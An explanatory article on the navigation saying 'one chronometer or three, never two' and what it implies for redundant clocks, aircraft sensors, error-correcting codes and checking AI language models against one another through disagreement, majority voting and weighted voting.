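# Two or three AI models: can disagreement show which one is wrong?

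## What is the chronometer rule?

The chronometer rule is a navigation saying that a ship should carry one chronometer or three, but never two. A chronometer is a clock accurate enough to find a ship's east–west position at sea. If a ship carries two and they show different times, the navigator knows that at least one is wrong but cannot tell which. With three, the navigator can go by the two that agree. Engineers use the same reasoning when they build computers that must keep working after a fault. The rule also bears on the newer practice of having one AI model check another's answers. When the two models disagree, the user, like the navigator with two clocks, seems unable to tell which is wrong.

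### How a clock gives longitude

The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, which is 15 degrees an hour, or one degree every four minutes. A navigator finds local time from the sun or stars with a sextant, an instrument for measuring angles, and reads the time at Greenwich from the chronometer. The difference between the two times gives the longitude. If the sun reaches its highest point when it is 3:20 in the afternoon at Greenwich, the ship is 200 minutes behind Greenwich and so 50 degrees west of it. (The navigator also applies a small correction from an almanac, because the sun runs a little ahead of or behind clock time over the year.)

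A clock error of four seconds shifts a ship's calculated longitude by one minute, a sixtieth of a degree. At the equator that is one nautical mile, about 1.85 kilometres, and the distance shrinks towards the poles. If the clock is wrong by a minute of time, the calculated position of a ship at the equator is off by 15 nautical miles.

No chronometer keeps perfect time, so the navigator corrects its reading using its daily rate, the number of seconds it gains or loses in a day. Suppose a chronometer is 10 seconds fast on leaving port and gains 2 seconds a day. After 30 days the navigator expects it to be 70 seconds fast and subtracts 70 seconds from the reading. But if the rate changed to 3 seconds a day at departure and nobody noticed, the clock is 100 seconds fast, the correction is 30 seconds too small, and the position is off by seven and a half minutes of longitude. An 1881 article from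 the U.S. Naval Institute describes the method as assuming a constant rate for the entire voyage. According to MySailing's *Sea going clockwork*, what matters in a chronometer is that its rate is known and stays steady through rough weather and changes of temperature. In the post-war years sailors generally expected a rate of two seconds a day or less.

Even the best chronometers did not keep a constant rate. *The Marine Chronometer* (Gould, 1923) describes a trial in 1798 for which the London maker Thomas Earnshaw built two machines and sent them to the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, hoping to win a £10,000 reward. The Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, took each machine's average rate over the first month and then measured how far it strayed from that rate in successive periods of six months. The rules allowed an error of four minutes. One machine was out by 2 minutes 15 seconds in the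 earliest period and by 5 minutes 17 seconds in the last. The other went from 2 minutes 40 seconds to 10 minutes 19 seconds. The observatory could tell which had strayed further because it could check them against the stars. A captain who had sailed with this pair and no other check would have found them at least five minutes apart, which is more than a degree of longitude, and could not have told which to believe.

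### The saying and its origin

The best-known version of the rule is in Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about managing large software projects: "Never go to sea with two chronometers; take one or three." Brooks calls it an ancient adage and applies it to manuals. If a computer system has both a prose description and a formal one, the two will eventually conflict, so its designers should declare in advance which one is the standard.

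How much older the saying is remains unsettled, but it is very unlikely to be ancient, because few ships carried a chronometer before the nineteenth century. A similar joke about watches, which has no connection with ships, can be dated more firmly. On 20 September 1930 the *San Diego Union* reported that retail jewellers thought every man should carry two watches, and replied that "a man with two watches could never be sure".

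Naval practice fits the rule only in part. The Royal Navy began a general issue of chronometers in about 1825, and Gould records that for many years it issued only one per ship. If the captain or the master (the officer in charge of navigation) owned a chronometer, however, the navy might supply a second if it had one to spare, which gave the ship three. Gould gives no reason for this exception. Later retellings tend to present it as an application of the rule, with the Admiralty lending another chronometer because the officer's own would have made two. It could just as well have been meant to encourage officers to buy their own.

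*'A Place for Managing Government Chronometers'* (Ishibashi, 2013), a more recent history, gives no sign that the navy ever enforced the rule. It covers how the Royal Observatory stored and issued the navy's chronometers from 1821 onwards, and the main difficulty it describes is supply. Chronometers cost more than most officers could afford, and the Admiralty owned 140 of them in 1821 and 356 by 1835. In 1829 Francis Beaufort, who ran the navy's chart office, had an order form printed. Its standard wording directed that the captain "shall be supplied with a Chronometer", in the singular. Ships on survey or exploration carried far more. William Owen had eight for the African coasts, and John Ross took thirteen to the Arctic in 1818. Ishibashi mentions no policy of avoiding pairs, and on this evidence the rule is sensible advice about clocks.

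By the middle of the century, ships commonly carried three chronometers. Charles Shadwell, a naval captain, remarks in the 1861 edition of *Notes on the Management of Chronometers, and the Measurement of Meridian Distances*, his manual for officers who wanted to measure longitudes precisely, that ships which formerly had "one solitary chronometer" now often carried three or more. He attributes the increase to better workmanship and lower prices, although the step from one to three may hint at the chronometer rule. The manual also contains a blank journal for comparing the ship's chronometers every day, so that officers could notice if one changed relative to the rest.

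HMS *Beagle*, the survey ship on which Charles Darwin sailed, carried 22 chronometers when it left England in 1831. Its captain, Robert FitzRoy, printed a list of them in an appendix to the *Narrative of the surveying voyages of his majesty's ships Adventure and Beagle* (1839). Eleven belonged to the government, six to FitzRoy, four to makers who had lent them and one to Lord Ashburnham. FitzRoy had them aboard, bedded in sawdust, more than a month before sailing so that there was time to establish their rates. In the list, one chronometer is graded "very good", most are "good" or "rather good", one is "indifferent" and two are "bad". FitzRoy marked one of the bad ones as out of use from February 1835 and the other from September, more than three years into the voyage.

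The voyage also tested the clocks in a way that comparing them with one another could not. *Beagle* sailed around the world, so the time differences between its successive stops should have added up to exactly 24 hours. The total was off by 33 seconds, or a little over eight minutes of longitude. FitzRoy thought this was too much for ordinary inaccuracy and suspected that the ship's magnetic heading had affected the clocks together. If so, a vote among even 22 clocks could not have exposed the error.

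The saying leaves out the other evidence navigators had. The Whipple Museum's *Navigational Arts* says that sailors went on tracking their position by compass, speed and depth, and checked the result against chronometers and against lunar distances, a method that uses the moon's position among the stars as a clock. The safest course was to use all of these together. In the foreword to Gould's book, Frank Dyson, then Astronomer Royal, wrote that a skilled navigator could at best find a ship's position to within about twenty miles by lunar distances. That is accurate enough to show which of two chronometers is wrong if they differ by five minutes, which is 75 miles at the equator, but not if they differ by ten seconds. So a navigator with two chronometers was unable to tell which was wrong only if their difference was too small for the cruder methods to resolve.

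### The same rule for computer clocks

Computers on the internet set their clocks by asking other computers for the time, through a system called the Network Time Protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has published advice on how many time sources to use. The document's number is RFC 8633, and in it Reilly, Stenn and Sibold (2019), in *Network Time Protocol Best Current Practices*, go through the cases one at a time:

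- With one source there is nothing to decide. Any fault in it passes straight to the computer that relies on it.
- With two sources that roughly agree, the computer can easily work out the best time. If one fails, the other remains. If they disagree, it is hard to know which is correct "without making use of information from outside of the protocol".
- With three sources the result is more likely to be accurate, and the computer can afford to lose one. After that loss it is back to two.
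- With four sources, one can develop a problem and three are still left.

They recommend at least four sources. Their advice is more favorable to a pair than Brooks's version is. Two sources are better than one if a clock might stop, because the other keeps going, and they also make it easier to notice that something is wrong. But when the two disagree, they can't show which one is wrong without outside information. The fourth source is mainly a spare, so that three remain in service if one breaks down.

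Four clocks can still split two against two, as many did in June 2015 during a leap second, an extra second that timekeepers occasionally insert to keep atomic time in step with the Earth's rotation. Some operators added the second all at once, while others spread it in tiny steps over several hours, a practice called leap smearing. As Reilly and colleagues describe it, many computers had two sources on standard time and two on smeared time, and could not determine which was accurate. The sources disagreed because their operators had followed different conventions, not because any clock had broken.

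The advice also depends on using different kinds of sources, because four clocks that share a weakness may give fewer than four independent readings of the time. Reilly and colleagues warn that clocks from one vendor may have the same bugs, and that clocks from different vendors may still contain the same chipset (the core electronics) or run the same version of firmware (the software built into a device). Faults at that level are harder to diagnose than faults in ordinary programs. A satellite navigation system can also go wrong, which exposes every clock that takes its time from the satellites. Reilly and colleagues assume that most of the sources give the correct time, but an attacker who controls the network can falsify them all.

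### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

Engineers call the two arrangements in the saying dual and triple modular redundancy. In the dual version, two identical parts do the same work on the same inputs, and a comparator checks that their outputs match. A mismatch shows that something has failed, but the machine needs some other way to recover. The triple version has three parts and a voter, which outputs whatever at least two of them produce. A Czechoslovak computer called SAPO used this arrangement in the 1950s. If one part fails, the voter still gives the right output, and the machine can switch off the faulty part and continue with the other two. It can then detect another failure but again needs some other way to recover from it. The voter can also fail, so the designers of the computer that guided the Saturn rockets built their voters in threes.

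Four terms keep these cases apart:

- To *detect* an error is to learn that at least one of several answers is wrong.
- To *locate* an error is to learn which of the answers is wrong, or which of the sources.
- To *correct* an error is to put out the right answer although one of the sources is wrong.
- Errors are *independent* if one source's being wrong on a question does not change the chance that another is wrong on it.

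If you have only two clocks, you can detect an error when they disagree, but you can't tell which clock is wrong. A third clock lets you identify and correct the error, provided only one of the three is wrong. Whether that is usually the case depends on how independent the clocks' errors are, which is why a shared chipset matters so much.

The AI models used to check one another are mostly large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to write answers to questions. In one form of checking, both models answer the same question separately and a person or a program compares the results. This is the closest match to two clocks on a shelf. In the other, a checking model reads the question and another model's answer, then returns a verdict, perhaps with reasons. Its mistakes may then depend on what it has just read, since a fluent wrong answer can persuade a checker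 that would have answered correctly on its own. A verdict of "wrong" is still a disagreement between two models, either of which may be mistaken, though it may look more authoritative than a bare difference between two answers. Deciding between them takes an *arbiter*, which might be a third model, a test, a proof checker or a reliable source.

Disagreement is also easier to define for clocks than for AI models. Two chronometers always differ by some number of seconds, and the navigator decides how many are too many. Two models' answers to an arithmetic problem either match or don't. But two long answers to a medical or legal question may differ in every sentence and still recommend the same thing, or read almost alike and differ in one dose or date. Somebody has to judge whether they conflict before comparing them can reveal an error.

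Comparing models can also miss errors. A *shared error* is a question that two or more models get wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, the user can still see that something is wrong. If both give the same wrong answer, the result is *false agreement*, and the user has no reason to look further.

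## What can be concluded when two models disagree?

Suppose one model answers yes to a yes-or-no question and another answers no. One of the two answers must be right, so exactly one model is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, because the user would still see one yes and one no if the models swapped answers. If both models answer yes, they are either both right or both wrong, and their agreement doesn't show which.

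Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, starts from a difference between disagreement and agreement. If two experts disagree on any question in a test, they can't both have scored 100%. If they agree on every question, both may have scored 100%, zero, or anything in between. He says that agreement excludes no possible evaluation of the pair, which is slightly too strong, since two experts with identical answers must get the same mark.

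Counting disagreements gives a stronger result, even when nobody knows the correct answers. On a yes-or-no test, exactly one model is wrong each time the two disagree. If they differ on 20 questions out of 100, they have made at least 20 errors between them, and more if they both got any other questions wrong. At least one model has therefore made 10 or more errors and can't have scored above 90%.

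### An alarm that needs no answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm for AI judges, models that grade the output of other models. The user sets a standard, for example that each judge must be right more than half the time on every type of item. A program looks for a possible answer key under which all the judges would meet the standard. If no such key exists, at least one judge does not meet it.

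*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes the first version, which handles judges that choose between two labels. Suppose judges A and B each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Judge A passes 80 and judge B passes 20. The user wants each judge to recognise more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones.

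- Judge B passed only 20 answers, so it can have recognised more than half of the good ones only if there are fewer than 40 good answers.
- Judge A failed only 20 answers, so it can have recognised more than half of the bad ones only if there are fewer than 40 bad answers, which means more than 60 good ones.

The number of good answers can't be both below 40 and above 60, so at least one judge is below the standard. Which one depends on that number, which the user doesn't know. If it is 30, judge A must be below the standard. If it is 70, judge B must be, and if it is 50, both must be.

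In his 2025 work, Corrada-Emmanuel extends the method to three labels and tries it on 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two chatbots' answers and either pick the better one or call a tie. His two graders are GPT-4, which called three ties, and the benchmark's creators, who called ten. The correct verdicts could divide among the three labels in 351 ways, and the program checks them all. In none of them could both graders be right more than 46% of the time on every label, so the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above that.

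He could also compare the graders with a panel of human experts, which a user of the alarm normally couldn't do. GPT-4 recognised only about 14% of the ties, and the creators recognised a quarter of the cases in which the experts preferred the first chatbot. Both graders were therefore below 50% on some kind of case, although the alarm proves only that at least one of them was. The alarm is based on the best case consistent with the graders' totals, and real performance can be far worse, as the gap between 46% and 14% shows.

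The alarm gives no false positives, but very little can be concluded when it doesn't go off. It won't go off if all the judges fail in the same way, and it can miss an obvious conflict if it uses only each judge's totals. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives the example of two judges that each pick the first chatbot ten times and call ten ties, but never give the same verdict on the same item. Their totals are identical, so only an item-by-item comparison shows that they can't both be right more than half the time.

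All of this assumes that a correct answer exists. The human experts who graded MT-Bench agreed only about 80% of the time, and when two people disagree over which of two essays is better, it isn't obvious that either has made an error. Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm proves only that no answer key exists under which every judge meets the standard, and he accepts that one explanation is that the test has no correct key. He compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't show what caused the smoke or how to put out the fire.

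### Two models that are each right 90% of the time

Logic alone can't say how likely either model is to be right. For that you need to know how often each model makes mistakes and whether the mistakes are independent. Take two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Over 1,000 questions the expected results are:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
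|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 810 | 90 |
| **First model wrong** | 90 | 10 |

The models disagree on 180 questions (18%). They agree on the other 820 and are right on 810 of those (98.8%). So an answer that both models give is much more likely to be right than an answer from one of them.

If the user settles each of the 180 disagreements by tossing a coin, about 90 will come out right. That brings the total to 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, the same as one model alone. Always siding with the first model also gives 900. The same holds for other accuracies. If each model is right with probability *p*, both are right with probability *p*² and they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A coin toss picks the right answer in half of the disagreements, so the overall accuracy is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p*, and this is why two models can detect errors without correcting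 them.

Comparing two models' answers gives the user a list of questions worth checking. The first model alone makes 100 errors, and the user doesn't know where they are. Of these errors, 90 are among the 180 questions on which the models disagree. The first model got the other 90 right, so a user who always switches to the second model's answer will replace as many right answers as wrong ones. But if a reliable arbiter checks all 180, the pair's accuracy rises to 99%. The remaining 1% are the ten cases of false agreement. Real models often share errors, which makes this group larger.

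### When one model is known to be better

The symmetry breaks if the user knows that one model is more accurate. Suppose the first is right 95% of the time and the second 80%, again on yes-or-no questions and with independent errors. There are two ways for them to disagree:

- The first is right and the second wrong, with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.
- The first is wrong and the second right, with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.

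The two models disagree on 23% of questions, and when they do, the first model is right about 83% of the time (0.19/0.23). A navigator who knew that one chronometer was much steadier than the other could reason the same way.

This tells the user which answer to prefer, but it doesn't make the pair more accurate than the better model alone. Siding with the first model in every disagreement means always using its answer, which scores 95% with or without the second model. The second model does help the user judge how much to trust each answer. The chance that the first model is right falls from 95% to 83% when the second disagrees, and rises to about 99% when it agrees.

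To beat 95%, the user would need to know something about the particular question. For example, if the second model were better at chemistry, it would make sense to side with it on chemistry questions. Overall accuracy figures don't show which model is better at a given subject. They also usually come from a test with known answers, and may not hold for a different kind of question.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose each question has four options and each model is right 60% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. The models then disagree on about 59% of questions. Each model is right in about 41% of those disagreements, and neither is right in the other 18%. An arbiter who only chooses between the two models' answers will get that 18% wrong.

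*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a project in which pairs of models transcribed French medical directories from the late nineteenth century. If both models in a pair gave the same text for a field, such as a name or address, the system accepted it. If they differed, a person checked the original page and decided. One page has "Taibout", hyphenated across two lines. Llama misread it as "Taitbout" and Grok misread it as "Taihout". The person who checked the page still chose "Taitbout". The other pair, Claude and Qwen, both read "Taitbout", so the system accepted the mistake without showing it to anyone.

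### Are two models worse than one?

According to Brooks's version of the saying, sailors should never take two chronometers, which implies that adding a second one does harm. Adding a second AI model can reduce accuracy. If a user has a model that is right 95% of the time, adds one that is right 80% of the time and settles disagreements by coin toss, accuracy falls to 87.5%. This happens because the user treats the two models as equals, and a user who knows which is better can avoid it by ignoring the weaker one.

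In most other cases, the value of a second model depends on what the user can do after a disagreement. If the user of the earlier two models, each right 90% of the time, can pay an expert who always knows the answer, the second model helps the user decide when to ask. With only one model, every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, so asking the expert is worthwhile only if it costs less than a tenth as much as a mistake. When two models disagree, the chance of a mistake is one half, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than half as much as a mistake. When they agree, the chance is about one in 82, so asking is rarely worthwhile.

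Yi's transcription project worked this way. On a page with about 380 fields, one pair of models sent 70 to a person and the other sent 100, so the person could skip roughly three-quarters of the page or more. The second pair's models had word error rates of 6.9% and 14.1% on their own, and the person's decisions reduced the rate to 0.8%. The first pair's rate fell less, to 3.0%, partly because the reviewer accidentally left a whole entry blank. These rates come from a single page. In a larger set of 13,595 fields, Yi had people check 60 of the fields on which two models agreed, and they found no errors. That is encouraging, but a sample of 60 could easily contain no errors even if one or two in every hundred of those fields were wrong.

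Other systems use disagreement to decide when to pass a question to a stronger, more expensive model. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) applies this to small models running on robots and portable devices. The method doesn't need to be given correct answers, and it sometimes did better than methods trained on them to predict the small model's mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to compute how improbable the first model's answer is, which is a finer measure than whether two answers match. A high score marks the answer for further checking. This can catch errors that the first model makes with full confidence, which its own confidence score would miss.

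A product can also leave the decision to the user. Microsoft's Copilot research tool has a mode called Model Council that gives the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree and differ, and can choose one or combine them. This helps someone who has time to look into the differences, but someone who needs an answer immediately still can't tell which model is right when the reports disagree.

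### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers switched a software function called MCAS from one source of data to two and decided not to add a third. The aircraft has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. When this angle became too high, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review, a false reading from one sensor could activate the original version of MCAS. As long as the reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, false data from one sensor had activated MCAS.

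Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn the pilots when its two sensors disagreed. By mistake, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Even where it worked, it was only a message on a display, and MCAS still used only one sensor.

The revised software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Mechanics must repair the fault before the next flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' normal tolerances and for differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. For smaller differences, the software uses the median of the two current readings and the value it used last time. This limits the effect of a sensor whose reading swings back and forth.

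*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) contains the FAA's replies to the public comments it requested before approving the change. Many commenters, including the British Airline Pilots Association and families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, used the chronometer rule's argument to ask for a third source, so that the software could discard one that disagreed with the other two and keep MCAS running. The FAA didn't dispute the logic, but replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so MCAS didn't need to keep running after a sensor failed.

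The regulator also rejected a suggestion to go back to one sensor for each flight computer and let the pilots switch between computers. The change would have removed the comparison between sensors, so a single bad sensor could again have activated MCAS. For this function, two sensors are better than one, even though they can't show which one is faulty.

Adding a second sensor also makes MCAS shut down more often. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other. With one sensor, MCAS works from bad data on one flight in 1,000. With two, it switches off on about two flights in 1,000, because either sensor can cause a disagreement. But it works from bad data only if both sensors go wrong in the same way on the same flight, which happens less than once in a million flights. The second sensor is therefore worth adding if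 switching off is safe, but not if switching off is as dangerous as a wrong reading.

The FAA states the general rule in the same document. If an aircraft can't fly and land safely without a system, that system must still work after any single failure. Otherwise, it may shut down. Two sources are enough for a system that may shut down when they disagree, but a system that has to keep working needs some way to tell which source has failed.

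Sometimes the equipment itself shows which of two sensors is wrong. If the electrical circuit of an angle-of-attack sensor breaks, the unit that reads the sensor detects the fault and stops marking its data as valid. MCAS then continues using the other sensor. But if a bird bends the sensor's vane, or a workshop calibrates it wrongly, as happened before the Lion Air crash, the circuit still works and the false reading counts as valid. Only a comparison with the other sensor reveals the fault, and it doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the software has to switch MCAS off.

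## What does a third model add if errors are independent?

A third model can settle the disagreements that two models leave open. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of any three answers must match, so the user can take the answer that most of the models give. This is a *majority vote*. The simplest case is three equally accurate models with independent errors. (Real models share some of their errors, which makes a third vote worth less.)

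Suppose each model is right with probability *R*. The vote is right in two cases:

- All three models are right, which has probability *R*³.
- Exactly two are right. Any of the three can be the one that is wrong, so the probability is 3*R*²(1 − *R*).

Adding these and multiplying out gives 3*R*² − 2*R*³.

| Accuracy of each model | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 97.2% |
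| 80% | 89.6% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% |

Voting helps most when the models are already good. If each model is 90% accurate, voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If each is 60% accurate, it only cuts the rate from 40% to 35.2%. Below 50% accuracy, voting raises the error rate, because most of the models are then likely to be wrong.

The earlier pair of 90% models agreed on 820 questions out of 1,000 and were right on 810 of them. A third 90% model breaks the tie on the other 180 and gets 162 right, which brings the total correct to 972. In ten of the 28 remaining errors, the first two models agree on the wrong answer. In the other 18, the third model agrees with whichever of the two is wrong.

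When three models split two to one, the majority answer is no more likely to be right than a single model's answer. All three models give the same answer on 730 of the 1,000 questions, and that answer is right 729 times. They split two to one on the other 270, and the majority is right on 243 of those, or 90%, which is also the accuracy of each model alone. The same is true at any accuracy, because the dissenting answer cancels out one of the two that agree.

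### When the vote counter fails

The formula comes from *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962). Lyons and Vanderkulk were working on computers for spacecraft and military equipment that nobody could repair while they were running. They credit the idea of voting among three copies to the mathematician John von Neumann. In their version, *R* is the chance that a part of the computer works for as long as it has to.

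They point out that tripling an unreliable machine is a mistake. A computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure has a 37% chance of lasting. By their formula, three such computers with a vote at the end have only a 31% chance. They suggest dividing the computer into small modules, tripling each one and voting after each. With 60 modules and perfect voting circuits, the chance of lasting rises to 95%.

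The same arithmetic applies to a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. One model gets the whole task right 35% of the time. If three models work through it separately, at least two of them get the whole task right only 28% of the time. If they vote after every step and all continue from the winning answer, they get the whole task right 75% of the time.

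All of this depends on the part that counts the votes. If a computer has only one voting circuit and that circuit fails, the computer fails even when all three modules work. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore used three voting circuits at each stage, one for each module that follows, so that a failed circuit spoils only one of the three inputs to the next vote. But more voting circuits also mean more parts that can fail. When each voting circuit is 99.9% reliable, their example computer is most reliable, at 98.8%, when it is divided into about 1,000 modules. Dividing it further makes it less reliable.

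When AI models vote, a program usually picks out each model's answer and compares the answers. If this program returns a wrong result on 2% of questions, three models that are each 90% accurate reach about 95% accuracy together instead of 97.2%. Adding more models can't raise the accuracy above 98%.

### Two or three copies of a bit

Engineers who send data over noisy lines face a similar problem. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and noise can flip it on the way. The simplest protection is a repetition code, which sends every bit several times.

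As with chronometers, two copies of a bit are enough to detect one error, but correcting it takes three. With two copies, the sender transmits 00 or 11. If 01 arrives, the receiver can tell that noise flipped a bit, but not whether the original was 00 or 11. With three copies, the sender transmits 000 or 111. If 010 arrives, the receiver takes the majority and reads it as 0, which is right as long as noise flipped only one bit.

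Three copies can also detect two errors, but only if the receiver doesn't try to correct anything. If noise turns 000 into 011, a receiver who takes the majority will wrongly read it as 1, while one who accepts only 000 and 111 will reject it and ask for the bit again.

A user with three models has the same choice. If each model is right 90% of the time, taking the majority answer settles all 1,000 questions with 28 errors. Accepting only unanimous answers settles 730 questions with one error and leaves 270 for an arbiter. Taking the majority suits a user who needs an answer every time, while requiring unanimity suits one who can send doubtful questions to somebody else.

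More copies correct more errors. Five copies of a bit can correct two flips, and if five models make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. This requires five transmissions per bit, or five model calls per question.

### Calling the third model only when the first two differ

If the first two models agree, they already form a majority of three, so the third can't change the result. The user can therefore ask two models first and call the third only if they differ. On yes-or-no questions, this always gives the same answer as asking all three. The same is true for questions with more options, provided the user handles three different answers the same way under both procedures.

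Two models that are each 90% accurate disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions, so calling a third only when they disagree takes an average of 2.18 calls per question instead of 3. If each model has accuracy *R*, the average is 2 + 2*R*(1 − *R*), which is never more than 2.5. Disagreements take longer to settle, however, because the third model starts only after the first two have finished.

The user also loses a possible warning when the first two models agree on a wrong answer. This happens ten times in the 1,000-question example, and a third model would dissent on nine of them. It would also dissent on 81 of the 810 questions that the first two got right, so only one in ten of these dissents would point to a real error. A majority vote ignores them anyway, but they might help a user who wanted to check doubtful answers.

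*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a test of a similar system with four models. Two of them answered every problem, and the system called the full panel only if those two disagreed. With four models, this isn't guaranteed to match a full vote, since the other two could agree on a different answer and produce a tie. In the test, however, it was as accurate as always asking all four, at an average cost close to that of two models. With the same number of calls, it also beat self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking its most common answer. Starting with three models instead of two brought no further benefit.

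### When a third model does harm

Majority voting can be worse than using the best model alone. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and two others 70% of the time, again on yes-or-no questions with independent errors. The vote is right in three cases:

- All three are right: 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 46.55%.
- The strong model and one weak model are right: 0.95 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 39.9%.
- The strong model is wrong and both weak ones are right: 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.45%.

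The majority vote is right on 88.9% of questions, about six percentage points below the strong model's 95%. The two weak models correct the strong model on 2.45% of questions but wrongly outvote it on 8.55%. For the vote to beat the strong model, the weak models would each need to be right more than about 81% of the time. At 85% each, the vote reaches 96.5%.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested nine small models on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple choice. The models' individual scores ran from 24% to 75%. A plain vote, which takes the most common answer, scored 63.0%, twelve points below the best model. But on the 120 arithmetic problems, the vote scored 71.5%, while the model that was best overall scored only about 60%, below two of the other eight models.

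### Giving better models more weight

A user who knows how accurate each model is can give the better ones more weight. Suppose the 95% model answers yes and both 70% models answer no. If the correct answer is yes, the chance of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855. If the correct answer is no, the chance is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, yes is about three and a half times as likely as no after the models answer. The user should side with the strong model, which is right in about 78% of such cases.

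The same calculation is easier with odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The strong model's odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19. Each weak model's odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and two that agree have combined odds of 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44. Since 19 is more than 5.44, the strong model's answer is more likely to be right even when both weak models disagree with it.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each model gets a weight and the user adds up the weights on each side. A model with accuracy *p* has a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), its *log-odds*. With natural logarithms, the strong model's weight is 2.94 and each weak model's is 0.85. Two weak models add up to only 1.69, so it takes four to outvote the strong one. A model that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its yes counts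 as evidence for no.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors than the weighted vote if the voters are independent and their accuracies are known. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a short derivation for language models. With three models and yes-or-no questions, if the best model outweighs the other two together, the other two can be ignored. Otherwise, the weighted vote is the same as a plain majority vote.

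In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) extend the rule to questions with *K* possible answers, where each model's weight becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). They prove that the weighted vote is more accurate than each model in it unless one model has at least as much weight as all the others combined. If all the models are equally accurate, a plain vote is the best rule.

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when there are more options, because they are less likely to choose the same wrong one. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the 95% model is still slightly more likely to be right than two 70% models that agree on a different answer. With five options, the two weaker models should be more likely to be right.

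Good weights depend on good estimates of accuracy. A model that gets 19 out of 20 test questions right appears to be 95% accurate, but a model that is only 80% accurate has about a 7% chance of scoring at least that well. The correct weight for an 80% model is 1.39, which is low enough that two 70% models should outvote it.

In the test of nine small models, Rozza and colleagues set the weights from each model's accuracy on half of the questions and scored the vote on the other half. Weighting raised the vote's accuracy from 63.0% to 73.0%, still below that of the best single model. With independent errors and correct weights, the vote should have done at least as well as that model. It may have fallen short partly because a single weight can't describe a model whose ability varies by subject. The best model on arithmetic got 74% of those problems right but only 41% of the whole test.

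They got a better result by keeping more of each model's output. A model may favour one option only slightly over another, and an ordinary vote discards that information. They had each model answer eight times and counted the share of its answers that went to each option. With these shares, the unweighted vote scored 71.4% and the weighted vote scored 76.2%, just above the best single model.

### Deciding whether answers match

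A vote needs answers that a person or program can compare. Multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, but numbers take some preparation. For arithmetic problems, Rozza and colleagues looked for a phrase such as "answer is" and took the number after it, or the last number in the text if the phrase was missing. They removed separators, so that 1,000 and 1000 matched, and rounded to four decimal places. Responses without a number didn't count. A mistake in this preparation can make a correct answer look wrong or hide an agreement.

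One way to test whether two free-text answers mean the same thing is to check whether each implies the other. "Take 5 mg twice a day" implies "take 10 mg a day", but the second doesn't imply the first, because it also allows a single 10 mg dose. Whether that difference matters depends on the question.

A looser test counts two answers as matching unless they contradict each other, but this can make it impossible to tell which answers form the majority. Suppose three models date an event to "the early 1900s", "1903" and "1905". The first answer matches both of the others, but those two contradict each other. If another model judges which answers match, its mistakes have the same effect as faults in a voting circuit.

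The user also needs a rule for when all three models give different answers. If each model is right on 60% of four-option questions, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options, all three answers differ on about 21% of questions. One of the three is right in 93% of these cases, so an arbiter who can recognise the right answer would be very useful. Without an arbiter, taking the majority answer where there is one and otherwise choosing at random gives 71% accuracy overall, compared with 65% for a majority vote on yes-or-no questions with models of the same accuracy.

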